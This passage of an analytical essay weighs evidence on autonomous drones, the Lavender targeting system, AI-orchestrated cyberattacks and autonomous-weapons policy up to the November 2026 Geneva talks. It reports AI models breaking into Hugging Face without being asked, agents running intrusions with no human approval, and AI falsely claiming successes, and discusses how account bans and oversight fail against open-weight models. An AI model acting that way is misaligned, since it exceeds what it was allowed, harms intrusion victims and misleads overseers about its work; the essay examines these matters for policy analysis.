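A report in the last row has no value as evidence, because it is equally likely to appear whether or not anything happened. An allegation in a warring state's media, without wreckage or records, is nearly as weak. The Zaporizhzhia case belongs much higher in the table because investigators recovered code and drones that had no antennas.

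Every report of the killings in the Bakhmut test goes back to Kokhanovskyy, so the number of reports does not strengthen the evidence. On 11 June 2026, one day after New Scientist published his account, the OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026) described the test as "the first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing deaths in combat. The OECD entry is marked as AI-generated. The Tom's Hardware headline, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*, also presents the killings as fact. Two months later, Small Wars Journal rightly still wrote "if confirmed".

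Counting copies as separate evidence can give absurd results. Treating three reports with a ratio of 0.59 each as independent would lower the probability from 50% to 17%, which is below the 20% that would be justified if the event were certain.

According to Niles, in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, Ukrainian military officials did not respond to the magazine's questions about the test. Their silence is little evidence either way, because an army whose rules forbid such attacks would have reason not to confirm one, and an army at war might ignore questions about a false story.

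### Which way each source is likely to err

Both armies in Ukraine gain from making the enemy's drones look indiscriminate and their own look supervised. Niles reports that Ukrainian officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke said humans make the final decision. The evidence is also biased because wreckage falls where the drone strikes, so each side can document the other's failures much better than its own. Ukrainian investigators, for example, get to examine the Russian drones that hit Ukrainian cities.

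The effect of Kokhanovskyy's interest is harder to judge. Smith describes him as a professional gamer and wealthy games entrepreneur who now has a drone start-up. As a seller who wants looser rules, he is likely to exaggerate how well the drones find targets and to leave out any they should not have hit. These errors would bias the evidence on containment in opposite directions, because they would make the drones look both more autonomous and less prone to hitting the wrong targets than they were.

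The Israeli officers' accounts of Lavender probably suffer from selection bias. An officer who was disturbed by what he did has more reason to call a journalist than one who spent an hour on each name, so the accounts may be honest and still make the worst practice look typical. The army's statements probably make practice look better than it was, because they describe the procedure as if everyone had followed it.

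Anthropic's report on the 2025 campaign is more likely to overstate Claude's abilities than to understate them. In it, Anthropic justifies releasing such models by arguing that the abilities that help attackers are also crucial for defence, and adds that its own investigators used Claude extensively. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that the security researcher Daniel Card called the whole thing "a marketing stunt". News coverage then oversimplified the case. The headline of Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) gave only the upper end of Anthropic's 80 to 90% range, and heise online wrote that the attack "was prevented", although Anthropic had confirmed several successful intrusions.

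Anthropic's labels also don't reliably show how autonomy has changed over time. In 2025, Anthropic reserved "in the loop" for people who directed an attack throughout. In its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), humans "remained in the loop" by choosing targets and reviewing stolen data, which is no more than the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign did. According to the report, AI executed or orchestrated most of the operations in it. Anthropic chose which operations to include, so this is not an estimate of AI's share of all attacks.

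Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announces exploit_agent and promotes the company's own defence product on the same page. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked, so readers can't compare the headline with the damage. But Matthews quotes Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, saying that attackers mostly still go after "known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. There is good reason to believe this, because a company selling protection might prefer to make the threat sound more exotic.

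### Events that nobody reports

The known cases are probably not typical. Google's researchers found exploit_agent on an exposed server, and Otto reports that such tools leave obvious traces because they favour speed over stealth. More careful attackers are harder to catch, so they are likely to be missing from the record. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI-assisted workflow automatically rebuilt its tools whenever security products detected them, which makes its attacks harder to recognise and count. Attacks that use open-weight models are also likely to be missing from Anthropic's reports, because the company can see only how people use Claude.

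In war, the mistakes most likely to be missing from the record are those that nobody on the responsible side witnessed. If a drone without a video link kills a family in a car, its crew may know only that the drone didn't return. An army may record a dead militant when its analysts approved the wrong name and a bomb destroyed the house. Uneventful deployments also go unreported, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate.

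A clean record is weaker evidence of containment when some incidents go unreported. In the earlier example, the probability that a drone kills civilians it chose is 0.1 if the weapons are contained and 0.4 if they are not. If every such event became public, hearing of none would raise the probability that the weapons are contained from 50% to 60%, but if only half became public, it would rise to just 54%.

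People would notice a catastrophe, such as mass death or a long power failure, even if an army or company wanted to hide it. The premise that no narrow system has caused one is therefore fairly safe from concealment, although investigators might never establish that software acting alone had caused a power failure.

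## What limited the harm in each case, and whether those limits are holding

Only a limit that comes from a system's narrowness supports the two-property claim. A limit comes from narrowness if replacing the narrow software with a general AI model, and changing nothing else, would remove it.

| What limited the harm | Would it limit a general system too? | Is it holding? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone's software can only steer to a target and hit it | No | Yes, apart from some lock errors |
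| Lavender can only score people | No | Yes, as far as anyone has reported |
| Each drone carries one small warhead | Yes | Yes, for each drone |
| Drones have a short range | Yes | Less and less: technicians took the Hornet from 50 to as much as 250 kilometres |
| People must build and launch each drone | Yes | Less and less, as production grows |
| Israel had a limited number of aircraft and bombs | Yes | So far, but cheap drones could do some of the work |
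| Commanders capped the civilian deaths per strike | Yes | Only when commanders wanted: they lowered the cap, then raised it again |
| People approved the major steps of an intrusion | Yes | Probably not in exploit_agent |
| The AI invented some of its results | Yes | Until attackers automate the checking |
| Companies detected attackers and banned their accounts | Yes | Only for models on the companies' own servers |
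| Software makers published fixes | Yes | Only where owners install them quickly |

The drones and Lavender kept to their tasks because they were narrow systems, and that protection is valuable. General systems are less reliable at keeping to their tasks. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had not been asked to. A faulty Hornet may hit the wrong truck, but it can't steal a password, copy itself or move on to a different kind of attack. If a flaw affects every drone with the same software, the army can stop launching them.

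The other limits in the table would work just as well on a general system. They already did in the cyberattacks, where the agents ran on general models. Narrowness may even weaken one of them, since software that does only one job runs on cheap chips, which lets armies put it on far more drones.

### Many small explosions

A rough formula shows what a small warhead can and can't limit:

deaths by mistake = drones used × share that hit civilians by mistake × deaths per mistake

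The warhead limits only how many people each mistake kills. Ukraine reportedly used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or about 40,000 a year at that rate. If 1% of them hit a civilian vehicle by mistake and each mistake killed two people (both figures are invented), about 800 people would die a year.

According to CSIS, Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones of all kinds every month, which means at least 200,000 a month, or 2.4 million a year. If all of them attacked vehicles and made mistakes at the same rate of one in 100, they would kill 48,000 civilians a year. That would be mass death, even though every drone stayed within its assigned task and no explosion killed more than two people. To keep the total at 800, the error rate would have to fall to one in 6,000.

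The true number today is almost certainly far lower. Many of these drones carry only cameras, most attacks take place near the front, where few civilians remain, and a person usually chooses the target. But all three could change even if the software became no more intelligent or general.

Russia already attacks on this scale. In October 2025 it launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones (long-range aircraft that explode on impact) against Ukraine, or about 170 a day, but only 222 cruise and ballistic missiles.

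The need for human crews still limits how many drones an army can fly at once. According to CSIS, a strike with a single FPV drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone who monitors the sensors and jamming, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander. Flying a thousand such drones at once would take 3,000 to 6,000 people. If launches were automatic and one person could supervise ten drones, 100 people would be enough. Armies want autonomy partly because it removes this limit, so the limit may not last.

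The United States is trying to expand its autonomous forces quickly. The Pentagon set up its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million, then requested roughly $54 billion for it for fiscal year 2027, 240 times as much, though Congress could refuse. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the deadline for the new command to have its first working capability. The command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means building drones for less than the enemy spends on stopping them, and success at this would give an army reason to build more.

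### The case that autonomy saves lives

The best argument on the other side is that guided drones miss less often, since a drone that misses may come down on a house. At a hit rate of 15%, which is typical of what Ukrainian operators reported for unguided drones, an army has to launch 20 drones on average to get three hits, and the other 17 miss. At 75%, it launches four drones to get three hits, and only one misses.

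An army may use the improvement to hit more targets instead. In 1,000 launches, guidance cuts the misses from 850 to 250 and raises the hits from 150 to 750. The army would have to launch 3.4 times as many drones to produce as many misses as before. The effect of the extra 600 hits is harder to judge because it depends on the targets. Civilians are probably safer than before if the targets are tanks, but if they are misidentified vehicles, better guidance kills people whom a less accurate drone would have missed.

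American policy relies on this argument. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, holds that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians" when the armed forces adopt it appropriately, but it offers no data. The best evidence for the claim is the hit rates, which come from people who use or sell the drones. Airwars investigated Project Maven and found no evidence from Somalia that the software had reduced civilian harm. Nobody seems to have published a count of civilian casualties per strike, with and without guidance, against similar targets.

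Supporters also point out that machines can take risks in place of soldiers. After Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the United States used 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel to rescue its crew of two. That is a strong argument for uncrewed aircraft but a weaker one for autonomous aircraft, because a pilot who controls a drone from a distant base is also out of danger. Autonomy has an advantage over remote control only when the pilot's link to the drone fails or there are too few pilots.

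Faster defence is the most convincing case for autonomy. When 170 attack drones arrive in a day, many of them at once, a defending crew may have only moments for each. An interceptor that finds and hits a drone by itself could save people on the ground, and the drone it hits has nobody on board. The evidence is thin because systems such as Kokhanovskyy's battery of 64 interceptors are still in development.

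Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, raised a broader objection in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. He fears that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war. If he is right, a weapon could cause less harm in each strike but more overall. Events since 2022 can't settle this, because Russia invaded Ukraine before either army had autonomous drones in quantity, and Israel's war in Gaza began with an attack by Hamas.

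### Joining narrow systems together

In Gaza, the supply of aircraft and bombs limited how many people on Lavender's list the army could attack. Cheap drones could loosen that limit. The list had about 37,000 names at its longest, and one $600 guided FPV drone for each name would cost about $22 million, less than a modern fighter jet. A small drone would kill fewer people in each house than a bomb that brings down the whole building, but the army could carry out more strikes.

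Nobody has reported that Israel has connected Lavender to drones in this way, and the short range of FPV drones would make it difficult. But armies are building software that could make such connections. Ukraine's Delta system combines pictures and reports from drones, satellites, microphones and civilians, and helps units coordinate their drones. CSIS calls this kind of software an "orchestration layer" and expects that it will soon choose targets and attack them without an operator.

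A list-making program, a coordination program and a guidance program could each be narrow. Together, they could search a population, pick a person and carry out the attack, which none could do alone. A regulator who examined each program separately would find that it had stayed within its function. The combined system would still be narrow in the sense that it couldn't do unrelated tasks, such as drafting a contract, but it would no longer depend on the officers who now handle the steps between listing a person and bombing them.

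### Bans, fixes and open-weight models

Human approval disappeared faster than any other limit in the cyberattacks. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign made perhaps four to six important decisions per target, while the operators of exploit_agent probably made none for individual break-ins. The AI's false claims of success, which a person has to check by hand, will also protect fewer victims as attackers improve their tools, because a program can try a stolen password or run an exploit and discard whatever fails.

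Account bans such as Anthropic's work only if the model runs on the company's servers. An attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model can use it without an account, and the developer can't take the copy back. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that these models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

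If the gap was the same a year earlier, an open-weight model as capable as the one in the September 2025 campaign would have been available by about April 2026. From then on, a group could have run a similar campaign without any AI company being able to notice. Attackers have already started to run models on their own machines. exploit_agent ran some of its language models this way, so bans on its commercial accounts might have slowed it but would not have stopped it.

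The gap still gives defenders six or seven months to search for flaws with a better model than anyone can run in private, but this only helps if software makers fix the flaws and owners install the fixes. The gap helps much less against simple attacks. Britain's cybersecurity agency found agents exploiting missing passwords and badly configured systems, which doesn't take one of the world's best models.

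Fixes could be more durable than bans because they work against attackers using any model. In the earlier example, half of the remaining servers installed a fix each week, and an attacker who needed a day to write an exploit found 91% still vulnerable. If half of them installed it each day instead, the same attacker would find 50% vulnerable, and one who needed a week would find less than 1%. Faster installation therefore helps much less against the fast attackers that AI is producing than against slow ones.

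Companies are losing the power to cut off the American armed forces. The White House memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which their personnel depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The military has good reason to want this, since a supplier could otherwise switch off a system during a battle. But a developer that objected to how the military used its model could not cut off access the way Anthropic cut off the spies.

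### The American rule on human judgment

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". According to Small Wars Journal, commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force, and the 2023 revision kept that requirement while strengthening tests and reviews.

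The directive doesn't require a human in the loop. A commander could exercise judgment by choosing an area, a time and a type of target, then let the weapon find the targets. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", but the actual requirement is looser than that. The directive includes a special procedure for approving weapons that select their own targets, which would be unnecessary if a human had to approve every target.

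That procedure requires three senior officials to approve a covered weapon before formal development and three before the armed forces receive it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the procedure. Outsiders could not tell whether no proposed weapon had met the conditions for a review or the Pentagon had granted waivers. Congress has since required the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of a waiver within 30 days, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected length, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

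In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The memorandum's instructions for the update don't mention human judgment, but it requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A strict reading would rule out a drone that flies without a communications link to its operators. The Pentagon could also apply the requirement to a fleet as a whole, because engineers can correct the drones' software between flights.

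Gallego worried about how quickly the Pentagon planned to revise its autonomous weapons policy. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he noted that the 2023 version requires weapons to work as intended, operate within geographical limits, allow people to end an attack, and resist enemy manipulation. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to accidents that kill American troops, allies and civilians, and that enemies might cause such accidents deliberately to turn a host country against American bases. Russian crews already try to manipulate Ukrainian software by repainting their trucks to confuse it.

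Michael Horowitz, who led the last revision, was less concerned, telling NOTUS that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. He is probably right that no commander wants a drone that attacks its own side, but armies have less reason to care about the errors that worry civilians most. A drone that hits every truck on a road, including civilian ones, may look reliable to the army that launched it. Horowitz also wanted Congress to put the central role of human decisions into law.

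The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a text in June that would partly do so. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has lacked a clear definition. It would also require that people be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or end its attack, and that the weapon record the data and logic it used to select targets. Such records would have answered most of the questions about the drone in Zaporizhzhia. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The reports of near misses would help outsiders estimate how often these weapons go wrong, if the Pentagon published them.

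The same text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and assigns the realistic testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds. If the text becomes law, the United States will have better rules for each weapon, but many more weapons and possibly fewer people to test them.

All this concerns weapons more than target lists. CSIS argues that officials still apply the directive's definition to drones and missiles, although the software that picks targets and directs the force is making the lethal decision. It wants the definition to cover any such software that can act without further human intervention. Even this broader definition would exclude Lavender, because an officer had to act on each name. To prevent the 20-second checks, a rule would have to specify how carefully the officer must review each name.

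### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Its review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. The conference decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

Most members wanted to negotiate a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A dozen states wanted to finish within a year, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold followed the drafts and clearly sympathises with the treaty's supporters.

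Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Its chief delegate reportedly insisted later that Moscow had not authorised the delegation to accept any negotiations. The United States also opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to a Swissinfo report excerpted in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. By Thursday evening, the key parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording.

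By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the supporters had reduced their proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases had been removed. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years, which leaves open whether it will be binding.

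The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. Thöni told AFP that the talks should work out which weapons international law forbids and which it only needs to regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Campaigners called the mandate "watered-down". Both descriptions are fair, but the campaigners' fits the next two years better, because the agreement creates no new duty for any army before 2028, and Russia or the United States can still block a binding text then.

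Some opposing states argue that the existing laws of war are enough because they already forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon. According to Small Wars Journal, the United States, China and Russia also want to keep their flexibility and military advantage. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* records the argument that the United States may have to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

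The argument from existing law is the weakest of these, because that law doesn't settle whether a person must examine a target before an autonomous weapon attacks it. Fear of cheating is a better reason for caution. An army can turn a supervised drone into an unsupervised one with a software update or a new order, and a drone without a communications link leaves little evidence of who chose its target. Gerald Mako, writing in Small Wars Journal, therefore prefers international standards for testing and accountability to a total ban that adversaries might ignore. But standards also need verification, and a treaty could help by requiring the kind of target-selection records that the Senate committee wants.

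The 98 states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did with landmines in 1997. The treaty would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined, but it might make it harder for them to buy parts or find partners. Even a strong treaty on weapons that choose their own targets would probably not cover terminal guidance, target lists that an officer approves, or hacking agents.

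Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the Geneva outcome an "empty agreement". His institute's proposed near-ban applies only to systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, so it wouldn't cover most of these weapons. His reaction shows that he still doesn't consider them safe enough to leave alone, and he wants a separate treaty to control them. After Geneva, the earliest likely date for such a treaty that includes the main military powers is 2028.
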